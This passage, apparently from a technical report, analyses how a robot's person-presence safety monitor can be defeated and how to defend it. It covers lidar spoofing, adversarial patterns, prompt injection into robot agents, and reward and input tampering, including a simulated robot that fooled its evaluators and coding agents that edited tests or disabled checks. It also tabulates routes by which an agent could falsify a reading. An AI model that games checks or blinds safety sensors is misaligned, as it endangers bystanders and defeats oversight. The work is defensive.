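Several of the same researchers then tested removal at driving speed. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, describes an improved version of the flooding attack. Against two stationary lidars with fingerprints, the old version removed at most about 20% of the points in the target area, while the new one removed 96% and 100%. In the road tests, a person drove a lidar-equipped car past a pedestrian standing 2 m to the side of the lane, while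 a roadside device attacked the lidar from up to 110 m away. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian when the car was travelling at 60 km/h.

| Distance to the pedestrian (m) | Random timing only: no attack | Random timing only: attack | Fingerprint: no attack | Fingerprint: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
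| 30–40 | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

For the lidar with random timing only, the attack clearly worked down to 20 m, the car's braking distance at that speed, and still hid the pedestrian most of the time at shorter range. For the fingerprinted lidar, the 50% "success rate" at 20 to 30 m overstates the attack's effect, since the detector missed the pedestrian just as often without an attack. The researchers attribute the drop at shorter range to their device sometimes failing to pick up the lidar's laser, a problem they expect to be able to fix.

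The researchers also attacked a small vehicle while it was driving itself, although at walking pace and with an older lidar. The vehicle stopped 7 m short of an inflatable car in normal operation but drove into the car during the attack. When they injected a false wall instead, the vehicle stopped for as long as the attack lasted.

Flooding is easier to notice than the attack by Cao and colleagues because it scatters points at random instead of leaving a clean gap. Sato and colleagues think software could recognize this pattern and slow the vehicle down. Similarly, safety laser scanners already signal an emergency stop when other light drowns out their echoes. But none of the lidars in these tests was a safety scanner, so the results don't show whether an attack designed for one would trigger that stop.

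### Lidars that check their own echoes

More complex fingerprints would be harder to match by chance, but they are difficult to build. Adding pulses to each measurement increases the laser power that can reach people's eyes, and power used for authentication reduces the lidar's range.

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, vary the strength of the pulses as well as their timing. For each measurement $k$, their lidar chip is designed to send two pulses with a random interval $\Delta t_k$ and a random ratio of strengths $r_k$. It should accept a received pair, with interval $\Delta\hat t$ and ratio $\hat r$, only if

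$$|\Delta\hat t - \Delta t_k| \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad |\hat r - r_k| \le \epsilon$$

where $\tau$ and $\epsilon$ are small tolerances. The ratio survives the trip to the target and back because both pulses follow the same path and lose the same share of their strength. If a random pair of attack pulses matched the interval one time in ten and the ratio one time in ten, it would match both only one time in a hundred.

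The test target was a pedestrian 40 m away. Without an attack, every measurement succeeded. Under the flooding attack, no measurements succeeded without the new check, but 73% succeeded with it, so the pedestrian reappeared in the lidar image. Nonaka and colleagues scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the strength check to the recordings afterwards, rather than running it on the chip during the scan. They also worked indoors and tried only one type of attack. The 73% is therefore an early estimate of what the design could achieve.

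In *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) try to recover the scene after the attack pulses have arrived. A lidar records the whole returning signal in each direction but normally keeps only the strongest peak. Many newer lidars use several receivers to measure different directions at once. A flood of attack pulses produces the same pattern in all of these receivers, whereas real echoes differ from one direction to the next. A neural network uses this difference to find and remove the attack pulses.

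In real tests, the network recovered 92% of hidden vehicles when the lidar was stationary and 73% when it was moving. (The latter is a share of vehicles, so it is not comparable with the 73% of measurements that the chip protected.) A person is smaller than a car and may be harder to recover. The method also needs the raw signal, which most commercial lidars do not provide, and it adds a neural network to the trusted base.

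Even a perfect fingerprint wouldn't stop every attack. An attacker can capture the lidar's pulses and send them back with the correct interval and strengths. The copies arrive late, so a false object can appear only in the direction of the attacker's device and farther away than the device. An attack with a mirror needs no electronics. The mirror sends the lidar's pulse along a different path, so the echo is authentic but the position is wrong, and signing the reading would not correct it. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) demonstrated mirror attacks, but only on one family of spinning lidars, at low speed and in clear, dry weather.

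### Patterns that fool cameras

An *adversarial pattern* is an image that lowers the score a detector gives to a person, so that the detector does not report them. The attacker computes it in advance, usually by searching for a pattern that keeps the score low across many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions. Researchers have printed such patterns on clothing and objects. The person is still plainly visible in the camera image, so a better camera does not help.

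*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of sensor attacks on vehicles, drones and ground robots, explains why patterns meant to hide a person from a camera's detector are less dependable outside the laboratory. The pattern stays fixed while the view changes, so it is hard to keep the person hidden when either they or the camera moves. Many studies also assume that the attacker knows the detector's neural network in full, and attacks without that knowledge are usually weaker.

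A person close to a robot fills more of the camera image, which gives the detector more information. But a wrist camera may have only a sleeve in view, and a pattern on that sleeve could then cover nearly everything the detector can use. Lowering the detection threshold makes it harder to hide a person with such a pattern, and a slow robot can tolerate the extra false detections better than a car can.

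Few people would knowingly wear clothes with a pattern that hides them from a robot arm, so an attacker would have to supply the clothes or put the pattern on something else in view. Clothing can also hide someone by accident. In the IIHS tests, two cars failed to slow for a dummy wearing ordinary reflective strips.

A pattern can also change where a detector places an object without hiding it. In 2022, researchers showed that a printed patch could change where a collaborative robot arm's vision software located objects. The same effect on a person, which would go beyond what that study showed, would be hard to notice because the detector would still report someone at a plausible position. If a patch made a person at 1.0 m seem to be at 1.5 m, the speed limit in the earlier example would rise from 0.56 to 1.02 m/s.

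Attackers can also distort a camera's picture with strong light, lasers or infrared, or use a projector to cast a pattern onto a surface. Darkness probably makes a printed pattern less effective, since the camera records less of its detail, but it helps a projected one.

### Radar and motion sensors

A transmitter that imitates a radar's frequency sweep can create a false object or make a real one appear in the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues report that attackers can also hide an object by drowning out its echo, but this takes a strong signal, and the signal weakens with distance. Some radars vary their sweep at random, for the same reason that lidars vary their pulse timing.

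Many robots estimate their own movement with inertial sensors, which contain tiny mechanical parts. Sound at the right pitch makes these parts vibrate, so the sensor registers movement that did not happen. The sound source has to be close and well aimed, and background noise or the way the sensor is mounted can prevent this.

When a rule about people uses slow zones drawn on a map, a robot needs an accurate estimate of its own position to follow it. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on robots and vehicles that locate themselves by matching successive lidar scans. The attack injected false walls that moved back and forth, making the estimated position drift even indoors and in city streets, where many fixed features had defeated earlier attacks. The earlier separation example allowed 0.02 m for error in the robot's position, which may suit an arm bolted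 to the floor but not a mobile robot under such an attack.

Nagata and colleagues' defence compares movement calculated from lidar with measurements from inertial and wheel sensors. It detected the attacks with over 90% accuracy and then relied on the other sensors until each attack ended. To get past it, an attacker would probably have to deceive the lidar and the inertial sensors in matching ways at the same time.

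### From a false reading to an unsafe movement

A false reading harms someone only if it gets through every later processing step and changes how the machine moves. Zhang and colleagues studied how this can happen by reviewing 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences. For each attack, they drew a graph of the errors it causes and the conditions under which one error leads to the next. They don't give an overall rate at which false readings lead to unsafe actions, and the papers could hardly support one. Of 59 attacks on object detection or localization, researchers had tested only 4 on systems that combine several sensors.

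Combining sensors makes many attacks harder, but the protection depends on how the software combines them. Cao and colleagues simulated their removal attack on recorded road scenes containing 100 pedestrians and tested three detectors that use both camera and lidar. Without the attack, the detectors found 63% to 80% of the pedestrians. When the attack covered 4° of the lidar's view, each detector found only 4% of them, even though the camera images were unchanged.

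Zhang and colleagues identify several other obstacles for attackers. Tracking software tolerates a few missed detections in a row, so a removal attack has to last. Objects close to the sensor return more data and are harder to fake or hide. Complete driving systems filter out errors that would get through the simplified software used in many studies.

These obstacles apply differently to a robot that must slow down near people. In the earlier example, person and robot close the 1.21 m between them in about half a second, long enough for only five scans by a lidar that scans ten times a second. A well-timed attack therefore needs to hide the person only briefly. The short distance is a bigger problem for the attacker, because a person half a metre wide takes up about 24° of the lidar's view at 1.2 m, compared with 3° at 10 m. When Sato and colleagues widened their flooding attack from 20°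 to 30°, the share of points it removed from one of the fingerprinted lidars fell from 96% to 78%.

A simple monitor also has fewer later steps that could correct an error. In Safe Hands, a false "no" in the presence value immediately switches off the speed limit. A collision still requires the agent to command a fast movement while the person is in its path, but agents issue commands all day, so an attacker may only have to wait for this to happen.

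Time delays can also cause false readings. Zhang and colleagues delayed the lidar data from a recorded road scene by one second before combining them with the camera images. The detector then missed a vehicle only 10 m ahead. Some attacks create such delays by giving the software more to process. If a person and a robot are approaching each other at 2.6 m/s, they get 2.6 m closer during an undetected one-second delay.

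The review leaves out systems built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current agents. Its findings about filtering therefore may not hold for an agent that controls a robot arm directly from camera images. They are more relevant to a separate monitor with a conventional detector and tracker.

### What an attacker needs

Lidar attacks require a clear line of sight, suitable equipment and some knowledge of the target. Cao and colleagues assume that the attacker can study the manual or buy the same lidar. The roadside system that worked at 60 km/h was expensive and relied on a straight, flat road and a known lidar height. A slow robot indoors is easier to aim at. In a factory, though, the attacker would have to set up equipment near the robot cell unnoticed, and someone with that much access could probably hurt a worker in simpler ways.

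Robots in homes, hospitals and shops are more exposed because strangers can walk up to them. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, make this point about humanoid robots, though they knew of no major, publicly documented cyberattack on one. This is only mildly reassuring, since few humanoids were in use at the time.

For most indoor robots, the simple methods are probably the more realistic threat. Anyone can put up a mirror, cover a lens or move a marker. Developers have reason to defend against these methods even if they never expect an attacker, because the same conditions occur in normal use. Shops have mirrors, pallets block cameras, and robots sharing a warehouse are exposed to each other's laser pulses.

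## False readings from inside the system, and permissions that prevent them

A component inside the system may handle sensor data on its way to the monitor, so it could falsify a reading without a laser or mirror. This can happen when a model misdescribes what a camera shows, an agent follows instructions planted in its surroundings, or an objective rewards a favourable reading. Misdescription is common in commercial products. Planted instructions have reached deployed software assistants, but the evidence for robots comes from experiments. Nobody seems to have documented a robot that hid a person from a safety sensor to work faster, although simulated robots and software agents have interfered with other measurements in similar ways.

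### Models that misdescribe a scene

Vision-language models sometimes mention objects that are not in a picture and overlook ones that are. Overlooking a person is a missed detection. A model that answered once a second and was right 99% of the time would still be wrong 36 times an hour.

An agent can also distort a correct sensor reading. GPT-4o-mini, for example, kept treating a camera as disconnected after it was reconnected.

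Developers can avoid this by sending the detector's output straight to the monitor, as Safe Hands does, unless the model is itself the detector. In AEGIS, a vision-language model's count of hands helps set the arm's margin. Permissions can't help there, because the model is the authorized source of the value it gets wrong. Developers have to measure its errors and include them in the miss rate, as they would for any other detector.

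### Instructions planted in the surroundings

In a *prompt injection* attack, an attacker puts instructions in content that a model reads for some other purpose. People have hidden such instructions in web pages, e-mails and scientific papers. A robot's agent may also read signs through its camera and hear speech, so anyone who can put up a sign or speak near the robot can try to instruct it.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) tested how often two models departed from an authorized task after receiving a false instruction. The instruction reached the model as text from the camera, a printed note or an audio transcript. In half the trials, it followed a fixed script that grew more insistent over up to three rounds. In the other half, a second copy of the model rewrote the instruction after seeing the previous answer.

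| Model planning the robot's actions | Followed the fixed wording | Followed the rewritten wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 of 60 | 36 of 60 |

With the fixed wording, 10 of Haiku's 11 deviations involved the wrong object, while Qwen deviated in every trial in five of the six categories. Neither model followed an instruction to use a tool or sensor that the task didn't allow. Both models are small and now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents, but they show how much can depend on which model a developer installs.

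No trial involved an attempt to make a model misstate whether a person was near. Hypothetically, a false notice that the figures in an aisle are mannequins might lead an agent to report the aisle as empty. False warnings that a person is near can instead keep a robot standing still.

### Objectives that reward a favourable reading

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. A program usually computes the reward from observations, which the agent's actions can affect.

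Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the problem this creates. In their model, the observation $O_t$ at time $t$ depends on the state of the world $S_t$ and on a quantity $\Theta^O_t$, which describes how the features that matter for the task show up in the observation. With a fixed reward function, the reward then depends on the observations and actions so far:

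$$O_t = O(S_t;\,\Theta^O_t), \qquad R_t = R(O_1, A_1, \ldots, O_t, A_t)$$

Some variation in $\Theta^O_t$ is normal, such as when a robot turns its head. *Input tampering* occurs when the agent pushes $\Theta^O_t$ outside the range the designer intended. In one of the paper's examples, an agent earns reward for the diamonds it appears to have brought to a goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its own view, like pictures taped to a camera lens, and it earns the most reward by filling its view with them and then walking to the goal.

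Everitt and colleagues label most of their examples as hypothetical. In one of these, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to have arrived, and stops driving. They also mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more "likes". If true, this would be a present-day case.

An agent can gain reward by influencing something only if that thing lies on a causal path from the agent's actions to its reward. The presence signal can lie on such a path even when the reward function has no term for people. Suppose a delivery robot earns reward for each delivery and must slow to 30% of full speed near people. If people are nearby for half of its shift, its average speed is 65% of full speed. If the presence signal always read "nobody", the robot could travel at full speed and cover 54% more ground.

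The path shows that tampering could benefit an agent, but it doesn't show that a particular agent will tamper. An agent also has to discover the opportunity, and if it needs the same observations for its work, corrupting them makes that work harder. Everitt and colleagues note that this restraint disappears when the agent and the reward function use different observations. By the same reasoning, a robot that navigates with its own cameras loses nothing if something covers a separate safety scanner. An independent sensor is otherwise the better design, but it needs more physical protection.

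One remedy in the paper is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on raw observations. An agent that has taped a diamond to its lens presumably still has an internal record that the diamond is fake. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly, and nobody yet has a reliable way to interpret the beliefs of a large neural network. It is more practical to prevent the agent's actions from affecting the reading, and permissions are one way to do that.

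### What simulated robots and software agents have done

The best-known physical example is a simulated robot described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). People watched pairs of short clips and chose the one closer to the desired behavior. A program inferred a reward function from their choices, and the robot learned to maximize it. The robot was supposed to grasp items, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the item so that it only appeared to be holding the item.

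The camera worked correctly and nobody altered the picture. Training reinforced whatever the evaluators preferred, and they could not judge depth from that angle, so the robot could mislead them without any notion of deceiving people. OpenAI fixed the fault by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues. A robot arm that comes between a camera and a bystander would hide the bystander in the same way.

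In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 anecdotes of surprising AI behavior, mostly first-hand accounts from research on other questions. They argue that large pretrained models have not removed AI's tendency to satisfy the letter of an objective, and can make it worse.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a more controlled experiment, in which researchers built sensor faults into simulated robots. In one simulation, a legged robot received extra reward when it ran fast and hit the ground hard, to imitate a motion sensor that fails under shock. A standard learning algorithm did worse at the actual task with this bonus than without it. Because the researchers added the fault themselves, the result is little evidence of whether a robot would find a fault that raises its reward unaided. In another simulation,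 a robot arm usually discovered the false reward only when its real target happened to lie in the same small region.

Software agents have gone further, perhaps because the checks on their work are files they can edit. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites earlier studies in which agents disabled checks, leaked the correct answers and falsified intermediate results in test environments. Programmers have reported similar behavior from commercial coding agents, such as changing a failing test instead of the faulty program. The paper mainly examines agents that modify their own tools, where a change made to pass one task can carry over to all later tasks. An agent that could do this on a robot might raise a person detector's threshold because false alarms were slowing it down. The change would look like an improvement, but the detector would miss more people from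 then on.

### Detecting tampering when every measurement agrees

More sensors help only if the agent cannot falsify them all together. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) studied AI systems that interfere with several measurements so that a bad outcome looks good. They built four text datasets in which each example describes a situation and includes several yes-or-no measurements and the true outcome.

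In the *trusted* part of each dataset, the measurements always match the truth. This part represents simple situations that people understand well enough to rule out tampering. In the *untrusted* part, the measurements are sometimes all "yes" when the true answer is "no". A detection method may use the measurements from both parts, but not the true answers for the untrusted part. Its score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real "yes" above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

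The simplest dataset consists of short programs in which a robber may steal a diamond from a vault. The measurements check how shiny and hard the contents are, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one fake case, a rock of the same hardness has replaced the diamond, and the program has altered the outputs of the other two checks. The other datasets contain stories about an AI that may deceive its auditors, texts rewritten to give misleading signs of a property, and functions that pass their tests but are wrong.

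One of the methods looks for traces of partial tampering. It takes a language model trained to predict the measurements and trains a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to recognize cases where the measurements disagree, on the assumption that these cases involve something like tampering. If the model represents successful tampering in a similar way, the classifier should detect that too.

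On the diamond dataset, this method and three others beat the simple baselines, although the paper's text and summary table are inconsistent about how close they came to a classifier trained on the true answers. Looking for partial tampering worked best on the stories, though it was far from perfect, and it also beat the baselines on the rewritten texts. On the functions, which Roger and colleagues consider closest to a problem developers will soon face, the new methods did worse than the baselines.

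The researchers wrote or prompted the tampering themselves instead of training a model to tamper, and none of the datasets involves a physical sensor. If the method were applied to a robot, the trusted part of the data might be recordings made while a supervisor watched the room, and a fake "yes" would be a camera, a scanner and a door sensor all reporting that the room was empty while someone stood there. The method would also need a model that could predict how the agent's actions affect each sensor, which a simple monitor doesn't have.

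In later work on a related approach, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained detectors to flag cases in which a model's internal activity differs substantially from its activity in training. Some detectors did well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. Johnston et al. suggest that the technique may suit low-stakes uses, but limiting an agent's speed near a person is a high-stakes use.

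### Penalties for touching the sensor

A designer can also try to remove an AI's incentive to tamper. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, works through this approach for a hypothetical future AI whose reward depends on a sensor's count of paperclips. The AI could raise the count by making more paperclips or by tampering with the sensor or its own computer.

The design first caps the reward at $M$ per time step, say 5,000 paperclips, so that a forged count of a trillion is worth no more than a very good day's work. If rewards one step later count for a fraction $\gamma$ as much, tampering can never be worth more in total than

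$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t M = \frac{M}{1-\gamma}$$

Sensors like those in a burglar alarm then guard a zone around the counting sensor and another around the computer. The breach signal is 1 while anything is inside a zone and 0 otherwise, and the reward becomes

$$R = \min(M,\ \text{count}) - \beta B \times \text{breach}$$

Suppose the agent has a plan that can gain at most $B$, and it estimates a 99% chance of going undetected. With $\beta = 200$, the expected penalty for a breach lasting one time step is $0.01 \times 200 \times B = 2B$, so the plan is worth at most $-B$. Honest work is worth more than that, so the agent has no reason to try the plan. In general, a plan with an estimated detection probability $q$ is worth at most $B(1 - \beta q)$, and the penalty removes the incentive when $\beta > 1/q$.

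| Detection probability as the agent estimates it | Most that tampering can be worth, with $\beta$ = 200 |
|---|---|
| 1% | $-B$ |
| 0.5% | 0 |
| 0.1% | $0.80B$ |
| 0.027% | $0.95B$ |

The deterrent depends on how likely the agent thinks the breach sensor is to react, not on the sensor's actual quality. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) illustrates this with a thought experiment, which is also the source of the probability in the last row. An agent considers painting one of its robots with pink polka dots and driving it into the building that houses its computer. Its training data contain no spotted robots, and it wrongly predicts that the sensors have only a 0.027% chance per time step of reacting to one. The agent therefore goes ahead, and even if the alarm sounds immediately, the penalty comes too late to deter it.

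Raising $\beta$ further covers smaller probabilities, but an enormous penalty would lead a capable agent to put its resources into guarding the zone against storms and intruders, and it might harm people who had no intention of going near the zone. The breach sensors also don't prevent an agent from staging fake scenes in front of the counting sensor from outside the zone. Holtman relies on people to find such loopholes and update the reward function.

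The arithmetic also assumes that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) trained simulated agents that could either fetch a key and open a door or use a tampering action to satisfy an internal reward signal capped at 0.75. In all 80 runs with tampering available, the agents used it, and they opened the door in only 14% to 17% of episodes. In a later check on fixed layouts, the best solutions that opened the door earned more than twice as much reward as the agents did. The cap limited the reward from tampering but did not prevent it, because the agents had settled into a suboptimal habit.

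Most agents that now control robots are pretrained models and do not calculate an expected reward before each action, so a penalty can influence them only through training. A breach sensor is still useful with such an agent because the monitor can stop the robot whenever something enters the zone around a safety camera, regardless of the agent's estimates.

### Ways to change a reading

An agent has write access to the presence signal if it can change the signal by any means, including physical ones. The table lists eight routes.

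| Route | Example of a change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Message | A program sends its own "nobody near" | The monitor stores a false value |
| Driver, the software that reads the sensor | It delivers an old image as the current one | Someone who has just arrived does not appear |
| Configuration | A higher detection threshold or a smaller protective field | Fewer people trigger the rule |
| Calibration | Distances come out 10% too long | A person at 1.0 m appears to be at 1.1 m |
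| Clock | Readings carry a time 0.5 s too late | A walking person has moved 0.8 m since a reading that looks fresh |
| Sensor mounting | The camera turns by 10° | A person 3 m away appears half a metre to one side |
| Room lighting | A lamp goes off | An ordinary camera collects too little light |
| The scene | A box stands in front of the lens | The box hides whoever is behind it |

Blocking one way to falsify readings tends to shift the problem to another. Holtman points out that encrypting the link between a sensor and a computer stops an agent from digging up the cable and injecting false data, but the agent still has a reason to attack the sensor or the computer.

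Passwords and tokens can protect the message, driver, configuration, calibration and clock, which are all software or data, but not the mounting, the lighting or the scene. Suppose a dark coat gives a camera 1,000 electrons per pixel under 500 lux of office light. If the agent switches off the lamps and leaves 1 lux, the same exposure yields 2 electrons per pixel. In the experiment by Pais and colleagues, the detector found no people below 3.5 electrons per pixel. A box 40 cm wide, placed half a metre in front of a lens, hides a strip 2.4 m wide at 3 m from the lens.

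A warehouse operator might let an agent move boxes as part of its job and switch off lights to save power. The agent can therefore blind a presence sensor without exceeding its permissions or having any motive to do so.

These cases are also hard to define as tampering, because a camera with a picture placed in front of it still correctly shows what is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues therefore define input tampering by how the observation relates to the features that matter for the task. For a presence sensor, that feature is the person, and the box breaks the link between the person and the reading.

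### One-way flow and reference monitors

Kenneth Biba's integrity model, a computer security model from the 1970s, is designed to keep less trusted programs from corrupting more trusted data. It gives every program and piece of data an integrity level. In its strict form, a program may write only to data at its own level or below and read only data at its own level or above. Information can therefore flow from trusted parts of a system to less trusted ones, but not back.

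On a robot, the person detector, the presence signal and the monitor would have a high level, and the agent would have a low one. The agent may read the presence signal, which it needs to plan sensibly, but may not write to it. Hardware can also enforce this one-way flow, for example with an optical link that has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other.

The monitor has to read the agent's proposed action, but the strict form forbids this because the action comes from a lower level. Designers usually make a narrow exception, in which the monitor checks the request's format and then treats it only as something to allow, limit or refuse. Safe Hands treats the commanded speed this way.

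The camera also breaks Biba's reading rule every time it takes a picture, because a high-integrity program is then reading low-integrity data. The room counts as low-integrity data because the agent can move objects in it, and no software setting can change that.

A set of levels needs something to enforce it. In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson described the *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data or another resource. It must be impossible to bypass, protected against modification, and small enough for people to analyse completely. The monitor in this design and whatever guards the presence signal should meet the same requirements. It is easy to allow a bypass by accident. Chepuri and Srivastava warn that a robot's controller must not fall back on the agent's raw command if the program that checks commands crashes.

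### Publish rights in ROS 2

ROS 2 is a widely used framework in which a robot's programs exchange messages over named channels called *topics*. Its optional security features identify programs by certificates, encrypt their messages and control access, so a developer can specify which programs may publish on each topic. A policy for the presence signal might look like this:

| Program | May read | May publish |
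|---|---|---|
| Camera driver | – | Camera images |
| Person detector | Camera images | Presence signal |
| Agent | Camera images, presence signal | Proposed movement |
| Monitor | Presence signal, proposed movement, joint positions | Motor command |
| Motor controller | Motor command | Joint positions |

Under Biba's one-way flow, applied to each channel, the agent has no permission to publish the presence signal or a motor command, so it cannot overwrite the reading or bypass the monitor.

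A real policy needs more than this table. The developer has to turn on ROS 2's security features, which are off by default. Programs that share credentials also share permissions, so the agent and the detector need separate credentials. ROS 2 programs often let other programs change their settings through service calls, so a policy that covered only topics would still let the agent raise the detector's threshold. A program configured for simulated time reads its clock from a topic, and the agent must not be able to publish to that topic either.

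### Source labels for each field

Topic permissions apply to whole messages, but one message can mix values from several sources. An agent's proposed action might combine a destination from the operator, a position from a sensor and a detail the agent read on a sign. Chepuri and Srivastava's AuthGuard-R system labels each value with its source: an operator, a supervisor, a trusted sensor, camera text, audio, a retrieved document, stored memory or the model itself.

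For each protected field, a policy lists the sources that may set it. Only an operator or supervisor can set the destination, and the system cryptographically signs the confirmed task before the robot starts. A trusted sensor may update the robot's position or report an obstacle. The agent can use text from a sign when it plans, but that text cannot change the authorized destination. Software outside the model attaches the source labels, so model output that attributes an instruction to the operator does not give that instruction the operator's permissions.

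In the 240 attack trials, AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 actions in which a model had departed from its task. The gate compares each action with the signed task by fixed rules, so the design comes close to guaranteeing this result, which mainly shows that the software implements those rules correctly. A smaller test better shows why the gate is needed. A safety check alone allowed all 11 actions that were physically safe but unauthorized, while adding AuthGuard-R blocked all 11 and still allowed seven legitimate actions. None of these tests moved a real robot.

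Once during development, the gate also wrongly let a robot return to base. It enforced the policy as written, but whoever wrote the task had left out the condition that the battery must be low.

A developer could protect the presence value in the same way by accepting it only from a trusted sensor. The labels would have to be assigned by program rather than by device, because the same camera supplies both the detector's output and the words the agent reads on a sign. A label also shows only where a value came from, so a value with a trusted label can still be wrong. If the positioning software places the robot in Room 101 when it is in Room 103, AuthGuard-R may approve a movement in the wrong room. A trusted detector that misses a person causes the same kind of error, and Chepuri and Srivastava place such errors outside their guarantee.

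### Falsification before publication

Topic permissions and source labels depend on the program that supplies the value. In September, Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Seeing is Not Believing* that ROS 2's security features protect a message only after it enters the secured communication system. If malicious software falsifies the data before then, ROS 2 encrypts and delivers the false message as authentic. They confirmed this on a physical robot arm and informed the ROS 2 developers.

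The finding means that the trusted base for a presence signal includes all software that can interfere with the detector before it publishes. An agent that can install packages or run its own code on the detector's computer may be able to falsify the reading even without permission to publish on the topic.

Running the detector on a separate computer where the agent cannot execute code removes most of that exposure. Signing the reading inside the sensor would protect it even earlier, before it reaches the detector.

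### Permissions over lamps and boxes

Lighting and objects need their own rules, which treat any action that reduces a sensor's view as a write to the presence signal. The monitor could refuse to switch off a lamp while the robot is moving in the area the lamp lights. Before the agent puts down a box, the monitor could calculate which part of the floor the box would hide from the cameras and apply the slow speed there as if a person were present. Mounting a camera out of the robot's reach removes the need for a rule about turning it.

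A complete ban on blocking a camera would be impractical because a robot arm passes in front of its own cameras all day. The monitor can use the arm's reported joint positions to work out what the arm is hiding, provided those positions are correct. A second camera on the opposite wall reduces the hidden area and makes one box less likely to block both views.

Rules about an agent's own actions don't cover actions it asks others to take. It might tell a worker to leave a pallet in the aisle, or ask the building's control system to dim the lights. Both are allowed to do these things, and the monitor never receives a command it could block. A light meter beside the camera would detect the dimming whoever caused it, and wiring the lamps over the work area to a circuit that only staff can switch would prevent the control system from dimming them.

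## Signed sensor readings and monitors that check evidence

Permissions keep an agent from publishing a false presence signal, but they rely on every program between the sensor and the monitor to pass the data on unchanged. A *signed reading* reduces that reliance because it carries a cryptographic code that lets the monitor check which device produced the reading and whether anything has changed it since. A program in between can still delay or lose the reading.

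The path from sensor to monitor is also getting longer. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that many models that control robots are too large to run on the robot and depend on a remote server. They list intercepted and spoofed sensor data among the resulting risks.

### How a sensor signs a reading

The manufacturer or installer first stores a secret key $s$ in the sensor. In the simplest scheme that Richmond (2020), in *“Certified Control” Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, describes, the monitor holds the same key. When the sensor takes a reading $p$ at time $t$, it computes

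$$c = H(p \,\|\, t \,\|\, s)$$

and sends $p$, $t$ and $c$. The symbol $\|$ joins pieces of data, and $H$ is a hash function, which turns any input into a short number that changes unpredictably when any part of the input changes. The monitor repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If it gets the same $c$, it accepts the reading, because a program without the key cannot compute the right code for different data.

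If the sensor and monitor share a key, anyone who steals the monitor's copy can forge readings. *Public-key signatures* avoid this because the sensor signs with a private key and the monitor checks with a public key that cannot produce signatures. These signatures take more computing time than shared-key methods.

Some commercial sensors already offer signing. Hesai's *Pandar128E3X User Manual* (2023) describes a lidar that can add a 32-byte code to every data packet, using a standard shared-key method called HMAC-SHA256. Each code covers 256 distance measurements, the time and a sequence number. The packets also contain checksums, but these only catch accidental errors, because any program can calculate a new checksum for altered data.

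Camera data often travel without such protection. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), a threat model of robots controlled by language models, describes frames that arrive without authentication or signed timestamps. It also cites an attack in which hardware on the cable between a camera and its processor changes the picture before software can check it. According to MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security*, the industry group's specifications protect images from the sensor to the processor. One part, released in December 2025, covers the channel that carries camera settings. MIPI Alliance designed the specifications mainly for cars but considers them suitable for other machines that use the same kind of camera connection.

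### What a valid signature proves

A valid code proves that a device with the key signed exactly these data, but not that the data describe a real scene. In 2025, a camera user got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Signature-checking software accepted the picture. After a user exposed the flaw, Nikon said it would revoke every signing certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

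Malicious software inside a sensor creates the same problem, because the sensor would sign false readings with its real key. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) therefore recommends that a lidar run only software its manufacturer has signed, and that it prove to the rest of the system which software it is running.

A correct signature also doesn't show where the sensor is pointing. A camera that someone has turned towards a wall still produces correctly signed pictures. *From bits to atoms* (2026) suggests one remedy, which is to compare different sensors, for instance by checking movement estimated from camera images against movement measured by inertial sensors. An accelerometer on the camera housing would detect a 10° tilt, because the direction of gravity relative to the housing changes, but not a slow 10° turn to the left, which leaves that direction unchanged. Checking that a fixed mark on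 the floor always appears at the same place in the picture would reveal both.

A reading's code stays valid, so an attacker can record "nobody near" and *replay* it later. A counter prevents simple replay if the monitor accepts only readings with a higher number than the last one. But a counter doesn't show how old a reading is, so a faulty or malicious program could delay each reading by one second and still deliver them in the correct order.

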